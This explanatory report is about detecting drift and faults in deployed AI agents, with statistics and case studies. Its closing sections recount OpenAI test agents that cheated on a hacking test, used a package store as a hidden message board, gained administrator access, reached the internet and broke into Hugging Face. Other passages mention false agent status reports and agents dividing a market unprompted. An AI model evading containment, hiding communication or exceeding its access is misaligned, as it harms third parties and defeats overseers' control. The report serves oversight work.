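OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it still had the old version, but it could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company,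 but its account is plausible, partly because the company admits that it overruled its own testers' doubts.

### Changes to the software around the model

A supplier can also change an agent without changing the model, so an operator who fixes the model version may still see the agent behave differently. LeadDev lists three such changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default. On 26 March a bug began discarding the agent's earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April a new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls, which made its code worse.

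Anthropic says the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first it could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used different builds from the public, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but an operator could have just as much trouble noticing that an agent had become less cautious.

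### Habits that spread between agents

If ten purchasing agents share a file of notes, one agent's habit of skipping quotes can spread to all ten. Agents can also influence one another just by interacting. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), language models took personality tests before and after playing competitive games. Models with ordinary instructions showed more antisocial traits afterwards, especially if they had played against malicious opponents. Repeating the system prompt often made this worse. Restating limits works well when an agent has lost a rule through compaction, but these models had picked up a way of behaving. However, a changed score on a personality test is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a company's money.

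Testing agents one at a time can miss changes in their behaviour. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents developed biases that nobody could trace to any one of them, and competing agents divided up a market without being told to. A company with several agents therefore needs to test them together as well as separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests looking at how harmful behaviour starts, how it spreads, and whether the agents exposed to it reject or correct it.

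### How people get used to deviations

People may see an agent's behaviour change and still not treat it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed to hold in hot gas. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal after a flight in 1981, and found more after later flights. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. On the eve of the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but its managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and that the organisation had gradually come to accept the damage as normal because the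 shuttle kept returning safely.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 why work tends to move towards danger without anyone deciding that it should. An organisation has to avoid going bankrupt, overloading its staff and causing accidents. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both push work towards the limit of what is safe. People notice cost and effort every day, but they may not see that limit until they cross it, especially where there are several layers of protection, because skipping one usually has no immediate effect.

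The two reviewers of the purchasing agent face the same pressures. Every check takes effort, skipping one rarely has a visible consequence, and an automated reviewer makes their own checks seem less necessary. The Claude Code users who wrote rules to let commands run without approval fit Rasmussen's account. They are weaker evidence for Vaughan's account, because nobody knows whether they had first seen warning signs and explained them away.

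The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect. NASA could inspect the recovered boosters for damage, whereas a skipped quote may leave no trace unless someone keeps a record. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, too few to show that a risk was small. The purchasing agent makes 24 payments in four hours, so its operator can learn much more from experience. If reviewers properly check 1,000 randomly chosen payments and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. It may then be reasonable to check less often.

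That conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. The Challenger launch was much colder than any before it, so earlier flights were a poor guide to its safety. Similarly, the agent's past payments can be a poor guide to how it will behave after a change of model version. The company should be especially wary when the agent exceeds a limit and someone proposes raising it. There may be a good reason to raise it, but someone should write that reason down first.

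### The moving baseline

Software can get used to deviations too, if it compares each week only with the one before. Suppose the purchasing agent at first pays up to $1,000 without asking anyone. Its notes gradually record more exceptions, and the sum rises by 1% a week. An alarm sounds if the sum rises by more than 5% from one week to the next. After 52 weeks, the agent pays up to

$1,000 × 1.01⁵² ≈ $1,678

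without asking. That is 68% more than at the start, but the alarm has never sounded, because it registered a rise of only 1% each time. The same alarm would even miss a rise of 4.9% a week, which would multiply the sum twelvefold in a year.

Comparing each week with the average of the previous four hardly helps, because the measured rise is still only about 2.5%. An alarm that compares every week with the original $1,000 would sound after five weeks of 1% growth, since 1.01⁵ ≈ 1.051. The company should also keep the week-to-week alarm, because it makes a sudden jump easy to spot even when the total is still close to the baseline.

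### Testing against a fixed record

The company should write a fixed set of tests and record the agent's results on the day it approves the agent, as a baseline. The tests could include a supplier whose bank details have just changed, or an order slightly above the spending limit. The company should also save dated copies of the agent's instructions, notes, tools and settings, and record the model version. It can then repeat the tests, again with dummy tools, every week and after every known update.

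*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tests have to stay the same over time. The researchers ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, in the period before its collapse. The assistant's violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory. The emails had become more sensitive, so a simple count of failures could not isolate the effect of memory.

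The researchers therefore copied the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent save anything from the test. They also gave the requests to an agent with no memory. In simulated medical and university offices, failures caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. Their rate reached 30% to 50% in systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10% to 20% in one that relied on recent records. The researchers had chosen requests that caused trouble in a trial run, so everyday rates would be lower.

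A small test set can miss a small change. If an agent passes 80% of its tests, a set of 200 can reliably detect only a fall of about 12 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 tests of each version. A fixed set also covers only what somebody thought to include, and OpenAI had not included sycophancy. The company running the agent should keep its old tests and add new ones as it learns of new dangers. Reviewers can also compare recent orders with orders from the first month, without knowing which are which, and note anything that seems odd.

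When the results change, the saved copies can help the company find the cause. If the fault disappears when the agent runs without its notes, the notes probably caused it. If it remains, the company can try the old instructions, tools and model version in turn, as far as the supplier still offers them. Some changes will have causes outside the agent, such as higher prices.

Undoing one change to an agent may not restore its earlier behaviour. In a single pilot run in *Layered Mutability* (2026), reversing an agent's edit to its own instructions left its behaviour nearly as far from the original as before, possibly because its memories remained. Deleting most of an agent's biased memories may not work either, since *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a small share of them could do almost as much damage as a full set. Restoring the instructions, memories and tools together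 is safer.

Milder remedies help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Checking what an agent saves can help more. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents harmful tasks, and the agents learned reusable procedures from them. For one agent, harm in later, harmless tasks fell from 21.3% to 4% when the researchers checked each procedure as the agent saved it and again before the agent reused it.

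Operators want some changes from a fixed baseline. Das and colleagues' agents completed 47% of their tasks after learning, compared with 36% for unchanged agents, and restoring the original agent every time its behaviour changed would lose such gains. The company can keep them by separating tests of skill, where it hopes for better results, from tests of the agent's limits, where any change needs a person's decision. If it decides that the agent may pay $1,200 without asking, it should record the date and reason and add a new baseline, but keep the old one.

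Even deliberate decisions can add up to drift. If a manager raises an agent's limit by 5% every month, the limit will be about 80% higher after a year, although each increase seemed small. Every request for a higher limit should therefore include the total change since the agent's first day.

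## Finding out when the world has changed and the agent has not

Tests against a baseline can reveal a change in the agent, but an agent that behaves exactly as it did in January can still make bad decisions in June. Suppose the purchasing agent handles suppliers' requests to change the bank account it pays them into. It accepts a request if it comes from the supplier's usual email address and quotes a genuine invoice. It accepts 1,000 changes a month, of which about five (0.5%) are fraudulent. Then criminals start breaking into suppliers' email accounts, where they find genuine invoices to quote. Fraud rises to 4% of accepted changes, or 40 a month, though the requests look the same as before.

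### What changes in concept drift

Let X be everything the agent can observe about a request, such as the sender, the wording and the new bank, and let Y be the outcome, fraud or no fraud. The probability of each combination is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) describes how often each kind of request arrives, and P(Y | X) how often a request of that kind turns out to be a fraud. Concept drift between time t and a later time u means that

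Pₜ(Y | X) ≠ Pᵤ(Y | X).

Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014), in *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, use "concept drift" mainly for a change over time in the relation between inputs and outcome. Some later work uses the term more broadly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in P(X, Y) as concept drift, and distinguishes *real* drift, a change in P(Y | X), from *virtual* drift, a change in P(X).

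A change in P(X) alone often does no harm. If the company opens a branch in Poland, the agent will start to receive requests in Polish with Polish account numbers. Its rule still works as long as fraud is no more common than before among requests of any given kind. The change matters if the agent handles the new requests badly, for instance because it reads Polish poorly.

Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that reads only prices and stock levels may receive the same inputs while a supplier's finances decline towards bankruptcy. If it also received the supplier's credit rating, the decline would show up in its inputs. An operator can therefore sometimes make drift visible by giving the agent, or its monitor, another source of information.

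Surveys of the field distinguish four forms of drift by how the change unfolds:

- In *sudden* drift, the relation changes at a single moment, as when a leak gives criminals the company's whole supplier list overnight.
- In *gradual* drift, the old and new relations coexist for a while and the new one becomes more common. Some criminals still send clumsy forgeries, for example, while more and more use stolen accounts.
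- In *incremental* drift, the relation passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who slowly move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots.
- In *recurring* drift, an earlier relation returns, as when fraud rises every December because temporary staff are covering for the finance team.

Incremental drift is the hardest kind to notice from one week to the next because each change is small. A moving baseline hides a slow rise in a spending limit for the same reason. With recurring drift, earlier conditions return, so the company has reason to keep old rules on file with their dates, as it may need them again.

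### Why the first warning comes after 60 frauds

The company learns of a fraud when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid and the bank traces the money. Suppose this takes 45 days from the moment the agent accepts the false bank details. At 40 frauds a month, the agent accepts

40 × 45/30 = 60

frauds before the bank confirms the first of them. Meanwhile, confirmations of older frauds keep arriving at about five a month, so the company's reports still show a rate of 0.5%.

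The first confirmation on day 45 doesn't reveal the rise either, because the company is used to a few frauds a month. By day 52 about nine confirmations have arrived in a week instead of the usual one, and the agent has accepted nine more frauds. Even if the company changes the rule that day, confirmations will keep arriving at the high rate for another 45 days, because those frauds have already happened. The company can't learn from its fraud reports whether the new rule works until those 45 days have passed.

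Many businesses wait months or years to learn the outcome of a decision. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where a lender may not know whether a borrower will repay until the loan ends. Yet most published methods for detecting drift need outcomes immediately. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) call this requirement unrealistic in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*.

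When outcomes arrive late, a detector that relies on them finds drift late by the same amount. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a detector that needed 1,300 cases to find a real drift when outcomes arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delay didn't affect its ability to detect a change in the inputs, because that part of the detector didn't use outcomes.

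That independence from outcomes is also the weakness of monitoring inputs. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by Lending Club, an online lender, and artificially worsened the data in several ways. Four monitors tracked the loans' features, the scores a model gave the loans, and the model's confidence. Altering the features pushed some readings far above the usual alarm threshold. Changing only the relation between features and repayment left all four readings exactly the same. None of the monitors used repayment data, so they could not have detected this change, but operators who rely on such a monitor may not realise this. In the bank-details example, it would show nothing on either day 1 or day 45.

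Input monitors also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant change in the inputs and none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to affect a decision.

### How drift reaches language-model agents

A language model's knowledge ends at its training date, so it may not know that a tool works differently now. Some of these changes cause an error message, but others don't. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in the programming tools Python, Node.js and SQLite. One change made Python's function for adding numbers slightly more accurate, so its totals no longer match those already stored in a company's ledger. One of the software versions in the study came out in October 2026, probably after the models' training data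 ended.

The researchers built every repair that a fixed set of code fragments allowed and tested which of the wrong ones would pass a check before release. When the check used only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, written from the release note to exercise the change, cut this to 6.5%. The improvement was smaller when GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote whole programs. It made few mistakes, but among its wrong programs that ran without an error on typical inputs, the added input cut the share that passed only from 71% to 48%. An operator who reads that a tool has changed should therefore add a test for that change rather than rely on the earlier tests. Writing the test this way requires the change to come with a release note.

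Changes to how an agent calls a tool tend to be easier to catch. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested agents after harmless changes such as renamed fields and extra tools. A small repair program raised the accuracy of one model's calls from 58% to 80.5% on one set of tasks, without retraining. An automatic check of the call's format could detect most of the main model's remaining errors.

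Notes an agent saved during earlier tasks can also go out of date. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), few systems record which version of a tool a note applies to, even though each change to a tool can make more notes wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of reusable skills for agents, points out that an attacker can exploit this by changing the conditions a skill relies on without touching the skill itself.

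### What agents do when nobody announces the change

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured the effect of outdated notes in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and email. An agent did each task six times and could save notes between attempts. In one version, the data stayed the same. In the other, the researchers changed it before the fourth attempt without telling the agent, so that the right answer or recipient was different. For example, a phone number might now belong to somebody else. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a medium-sized open model. The table covers the last three attempts at 700 tasks.

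| Agent | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Reused its notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Checked the facts behind each note first | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Notes helped the agent while the data stayed the same but badly hurt its performance once the data changed. In a separate count of tasks that called for an action, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, sometimes paying the wrong person. The agent without notes acted on the wrong target once. The researchers made every change affect the answer, so these rates don't estimate how often notes cause errors in ordinary use.

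The agent in the last row stored each note with the facts that supported it, and looked those facts up again before relying on the note. It also acted on the wrong target only once, and each success cost about a quarter less than working everything out from scratch. A purchasing agent could use this method for a supplier's prices, delivery address or contact person. The method would not stop the bank-details fraud, because the facts behind the agent's decision still hold. The email address is right and the invoice is genuine, and no database the agent can consult records that a criminal wrote the message.

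An agent might also work out from its results that a rule has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) gave eight models a series of decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best. The agent could test invented cases to learn the rule, and it received a score after each batch of real cases. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another without telling the agent.

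Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest overall, with 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 62. The six models that had learned something useful lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Models more often missed that a factor had reversed than that a new factor had replaced an old one.

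Forcing the agents to try more cases didn't help, and the researchers suspect the agents chose uninformative ones. The hidden rules were much simpler than a real market, and the test did not include the strongest models now available. But the agents in the test had the advantage of receiving their scores at once, while the purchasing agent has to wait 45 days.

Agents notice faults far more reliably when they get an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models, and many of the trials contained a single deliberate fault. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. The wrong values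 were often conspicuous, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, whereas after concept drift every value the agent reads may be correct.

### When a rule makes itself false

An agent's own decisions can change the world it acts in. A service that predicts light traffic on a road may send so many drivers there that the road fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give this as an example of a self-negating prediction. Predictions can also fulfil themselves, as when a video site expects a visitor to like a video and displays it so prominently that the visitor watches it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction* in 2020 as a mathematical account of such effects in machine learning. In the usual theory, the data come from a fixed source. In theirs, the source D(θ) depends on θ, the settings of the model in use, so the error that matters is

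Risk(θ, D(θ)),

the model's error on the data that its own use produces.

Suppose the purchasing agents of many companies use the same forecast ŷ of a supplier's delivery time. A shorter forecast attracts more orders, and more orders lengthen the wait. If the actual time in days is

y = 10 − bŷ,

then b measures how strongly the agents' orders respond to the forecast and affect the wait. With b = 0.5, a forecast of four days attracts so many orders that delivery takes eight. "Order here, because it takes four days" may be good advice for one company, but it becomes false when all of them follow it.

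Updating the forecast each week can solve the problem or make it worse. After the first week the forecast becomes eight days, which drives orders away, and delivery takes six. Delivery then takes seven days the next week and 6.5 the week after, and the forecast settles at about 6.7 days, which is how long delivery then takes. If more agents follow the forecast and b rises to 1.5, a forecast of four days would be accurate, but updating doesn't lead there. A forecast of five days results in a wait of 2.5 days, which becomes the next forecast and results in a wait of 6.25. Forecasting 6.25 days then results in a wait of 0.6, and the error grows each time.

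Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions on how the error is measured, repeated retraining settles down if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the model's best settings, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the error. For the delivery forecast, which uses squared error, γ equals β and ε equals b, so the condition is b < 1.

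A forecast can settle without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, because the data collected while the model is in use give no reason to change it, even if a better one exists. For instance, an agent that stops using a supplier after a few late deliveries collects no evidence that the supplier has improved.

Criminals respond to an agent's rule as well. If the agent accepts requests that quote a genuine invoice, stolen invoices become more valuable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to get a different result, as a case of the same effect. A rule against fraud is therefore likely to become somewhat less effective as it is used, and more quickly if many companies run agents with the same rule.

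### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2021 the US property website Zillow closed Zillow Offers, a programme that relied on forecasts of home prices to buy homes directly from their owners and resell them. In the third quarter the company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Its home-buying segment lost $422 million in the third quarter, according to the property news site Inman (2021). The company also announced it would cut a quarter of its workforce.

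The causes are disputed. When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it blamed a shortage of labour. Two weeks later its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid. The headline of ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds the business's need for capital.

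Concept drift plausibly explains part of Zillow's losses. In an unusual market, the old relation between a home's features and its resale price may no longer hold. But the forecasts could also have been too imprecise from the start. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so even a forecast that is right on average can lead a buyer to overpay. The published losses don't show how much each contributed. Zillow may also have influenced the prices it was trying to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites Zillow's public price estimates as an example of predictions that affect sales.

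Zillow's business choices did much to determine the size of its loss. The company expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it held or had agreed to buy (Fortune, 2021), which is not an enormous error for a single house. But it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow couldn't check a resale forecast against the real price until it sold the home, so it was buying homes three times as fast as it was finding out what they were worth. Limited resale capacity pushed some sales into the next quarter, which delayed that information further. With a tenth as many purchases, the same forecasting error would have cost roughly a tenth as much.

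An operator can apply this to an agent by limiting how many of its decisions can await outcomes at once. The purchasing agent normally has 1,500 changes of bank details awaiting outcomes, which is 45 days' worth. If the company capped this at 300, a 4% fraud rate could affect only about 12 of them before the first confirmation, but the agent could accept only 200 changes a month.

### What each signal can reveal

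The company can look for drift by monitoring the agent's inputs, tracking outcomes, making spot checks, and watching for disagreement between models. For a spot check, a reviewer calls the supplier on a number the company already had and asks whether the request is genuine. The table assumes ten such calls each working day to randomly chosen suppliers.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Result in the bank-details example |
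|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of request, at once | A change in what the same requests lead to | Nothing |
| Outcomes | A rise in any failure that people eventually discover | Recent failures, and the results of choices the agent didn't make | First new fraud confirmed on day 45, after 60 frauds |
| Spot checks | The current failure rate, if the check finds the truth | Rare failures, unless the sample is large | About two frauds found in the first week |
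| Disagreement between models | Cases that models with different knowledge judge differently | Mistakes that the models share | Nothing, if both models read only the request |

Spot checks work best here because they show immediately whether a request is fraudulent. At the old rate, ten calls a day would find one fraud every four weeks. At the new rate, they would find about four in two weeks, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then about 15 frauds would have got through, a quarter of the number that pass before the bank's first confirmation. Checking every request would prevent the frauds as well as reveal them. At five minutes a call, that would take 83 hours a month, which may well cost less than the five frauds a month the company used to accept, let alone 40.

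The calls have to be random, because requests from stolen accounts don't look suspicious. A spot check also needs reliable information from outside the agent's inputs, because a reviewer who only rereads the email will approve the request for the same reasons the agent did.

The company can detect a problem sooner by counting early signs of bad outcomes. If suppliers usually complain 30 days after the agent accepts false details, and the bank needs another 15 days to confirm the fraud, counting complaints would alert the company 15 days earlier, after about 20 fewer frauds. Some complaints will have innocent causes, such as a late invoice, so the company should compare the count with the usual number. Solozobov reports that the payment company Stripe uses early signs, such as disputed payments, in this way.

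Adyen, another payment company, runs "ghost" models alongside the one that makes its decisions and watches for differences, according to Solozobov. Disagreement between models is useful only if they have different information or different weaknesses. A second language model given the same emails as the purchasing agent would probably accept the same frauds, but one that could also compare the name on the new account with the supplier's name might reject them. A model with more recent training data may also flag a tool call that an older one would accept.

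Monitoring inputs is still worthwhile, because it takes few resources and can catch some changes on the first day. An alarm should prompt a few spot checks on the new kind of request to see whether it leads to more failures. The lack of an alarm is no reason to do fewer spot checks.

When the company finds that a rule no longer works, it has to update the tests as well as the agent. A baseline test from January may require the agent to accept any request that quotes a genuine invoice, so an agent that now waits for a phone call would fail it. Ren and Zhang ran into this problem when they changed the data in their simulated apps. The original answer key would have marked correct behaviour as wrong, so they had to work out the right answers again for every changed world.

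## Estimating how long a fault will go unnoticed

Random checks, repeated tests and calls to suppliers will reveal most faults eventually, but until then the purchasing agent keeps taking 600 actions an hour. The company can estimate in advance how long its checks will take to find a fault. The simplest estimates assume that reviewers recognise every wrong action they examine, but in practice reviewers miss some. Some of the faults found in 2026 had gone unnoticed for months.

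### Finding a rare fault with random checks

Suppose that a share p of the agent's actions is wrong. If reviewers check n actions at random, the probability that they find at least one wrong action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one action in 1,000 is wrong, two reviewers who spend an hour on 60 random checks have only a 6% chance of finding the fault. To reach 95%, they need about 3,000 checks, which take 50 hours. In that time the agent takes 30,000 actions, about 30 of them wrong.

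Reviewers need roughly 3/p checks for 95% confidence, so they find a more common fault sooner. If 1% of actions are wrong, they need only 300 checks, which take five hours. But the agent will again have taken about 30 wrong actions by then, because the higher error rate cancels out the shorter delay. As long as reviewers check one action in ten, the number of wrong actions hardly depends on the error rate.

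The company can therefore consider how much harm 30 wrong actions of each kind would do. Thirty late orders of printer paper would be a nuisance, but 30 payments to a criminal's account might ruin the company, so it makes sense to check every payment.

The 50 hours include only time spent reviewing. If the agent works day and night but the reviewers work eight hours a day, they reach their 3,000th check on the seventh day. By then the agent has taken about 88,000 actions.

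### Detecting a rise in the error rate

Most agents make some mistakes in normal work, so finding one doesn't prove that anything has changed. Suppose the purchasing agent has always got 1% of its actions wrong, and the rate doubles to 2%. With 60 checks an hour, about one hour in eight would contain at least two errors even at the old rate, so finding two in an hour is only weak evidence that the rate has risen.

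A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up such weak evidence over many checks. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses the normal error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that it wants to detect, here 1% and 2%.
2. After each check, software updates a running sum. A wrong action adds ln(p₁/p₀) ≈ 0.693. A correct action adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≈ −0.0102, so the sum falls slightly.
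3. If the sum drops below zero, the software resets it to zero.
4. If the sum reaches a set threshold, the software raises an alarm.

About 68 correct actions cancel out one error, so the sum keeps returning to zero at the old rate of one error per 100 checks and climbs at the new rate of one per 50. Without the reset, months of good work would build up a large negative sum, which errors from a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

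A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. A standard approximation for the delay, counted in checks, is

delay ≈ ln(A) / D.

A is the average run between false alarms, meaning the number of checks the software gets through before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old error rates, which measures how much evidence of the change an average check provides:

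D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is about 0.0039. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the delay is about 9.21/0.0039, or 2,350 checks. The reviewers need 39 hours to do these checks. In that time, the agent takes about 23,500 actions and gets about 470 of them wrong.

This approximation works best when false alarms are very rare, and it overstates the delay for small changes. It corresponds to a threshold of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2, which is much higher than needed for one false alarm per 10,000 checks. A more exact calculation gives a threshold of about 3.3 and a delay of about 660 checks, or 11 hours. An operator can find a suitable threshold by simulating many runs at the old error rate. The table compares the two estimates, assuming in each row that the operator set p₁ to the true new rate.

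| Error rate rises from 1% to | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 8,400 checks (140 hours) | 1,500 checks (25 hours) |
| 2% | 2,350 checks (39 hours) | 660 checks (11 hours) |
| 5% | 220 checks (4 hours) | 110 checks (2 hours) |
| 10% | 64 checks (1 hour) | 40 checks (40 minutes) |

### Why slow drift is harder to detect

The evidence from each check grows roughly with the square of the change, so halving the rise from one percentage point to half a point nearly quadruples the delay in the simple formula.

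An error rate that rises gradually is harder still to detect, because the early checks contain almost no evidence. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week. A CUSUM set to detect 2% will not climb on average until the rate passes 1.44%, since below that level correct actions lower the sum by more than errors raise it. The rate takes more than four weeks to reach that level, and in that time an agent working 40 hours a week performs over 100,000 actions. The company could also run a CUSUM set to detect 1.2%, which would begin to climb after about a week, though more slowly.

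ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs neither of the error rates that CUSUM requires in advance. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the two averages differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window grows, which makes smaller changes detectable. ADWIN usually needs more checks than a well-tuned CUSUM to confirm a small rise. It also loses the original error rate when it drops old results, so, like any moving baseline, it can miss a slow decline in performance.

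Any time spent waiting for outcomes adds to these delays. For example, if only the bank can establish that a payment was fraudulent, and it takes 45 days to do so, every delay in the table grows by 45 days.

### When reviewers miss what they check

If reviewers recognise only a share d of the wrong actions they examine, the chance of finding the fault falls to

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

A reviewer who recognises only half of the faulty actions needs twice as many checks, so the search takes 100 hours instead of 50. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, the search would take about 370 hours, during which the agent would perform 220,000 actions.

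One reason for such misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

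Training doesn't remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73%. If the other three cases were unaffected, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 23 points in each case where it was given. A reviewer who reads an agent's recommendation before looking at the order is in much the same position as these doctors, although purchasing is a different job from diagnosis. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has reached a decision may help.

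Some faults can't be seen in any single action. Suppose the purchasing agent adds a new contact for a supplier, changes a delivery address a week later, and then places an unusually large order. Each step is routine, but together they look like fraud. A careful reviewer who sees only one step has no reason to object, so more checks of individual steps won't help. Reviewers should therefore pick some orders at random and follow each from the first message to the final payment.

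The agent's own reports can also mislead reviewers, as the false status message in FORGE-BENCH could have done. If the agent records that a supplier has confirmed an order when the supplier hasn't, reviewers who check only the agent's log will find nothing wrong, so they need to compare some entries with the supplier's and the bank's records.

### How long OpenAI took to understand its warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off so that the test would measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and concluded that Hugging Face held useful material.

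The agents had begun to get around their restrictions two months earlier. They could install software through an internal package store, and on 12 May one of them used the store to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that were meant to work in isolation were using the store as a message board. By 26 May some had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time.

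On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought down the package store, responders to another alert found evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

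OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board and of how significant the agents' communication was. The detection delay was short in a narrow sense, because somebody had noticed by late May. But 55 days passed between the first internet access on 26 May and 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. An operator that counts only up to the first alert will understate the delay.

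### How Hugging Face noticed first

The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems early on Saturday 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations. That averages about 160 an hour, roughly a quarter of the purchasing agent's pace, but 7,677 of the actions took place on the Saturday.

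Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 14:14 UTC on the Monday, so it noticed within about two and a half days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and linked several of them. But according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the later timeline on the blog of the IT company noze, several layers of security had produced signals during the attack, but nothing had combined them or raised their priority in time.

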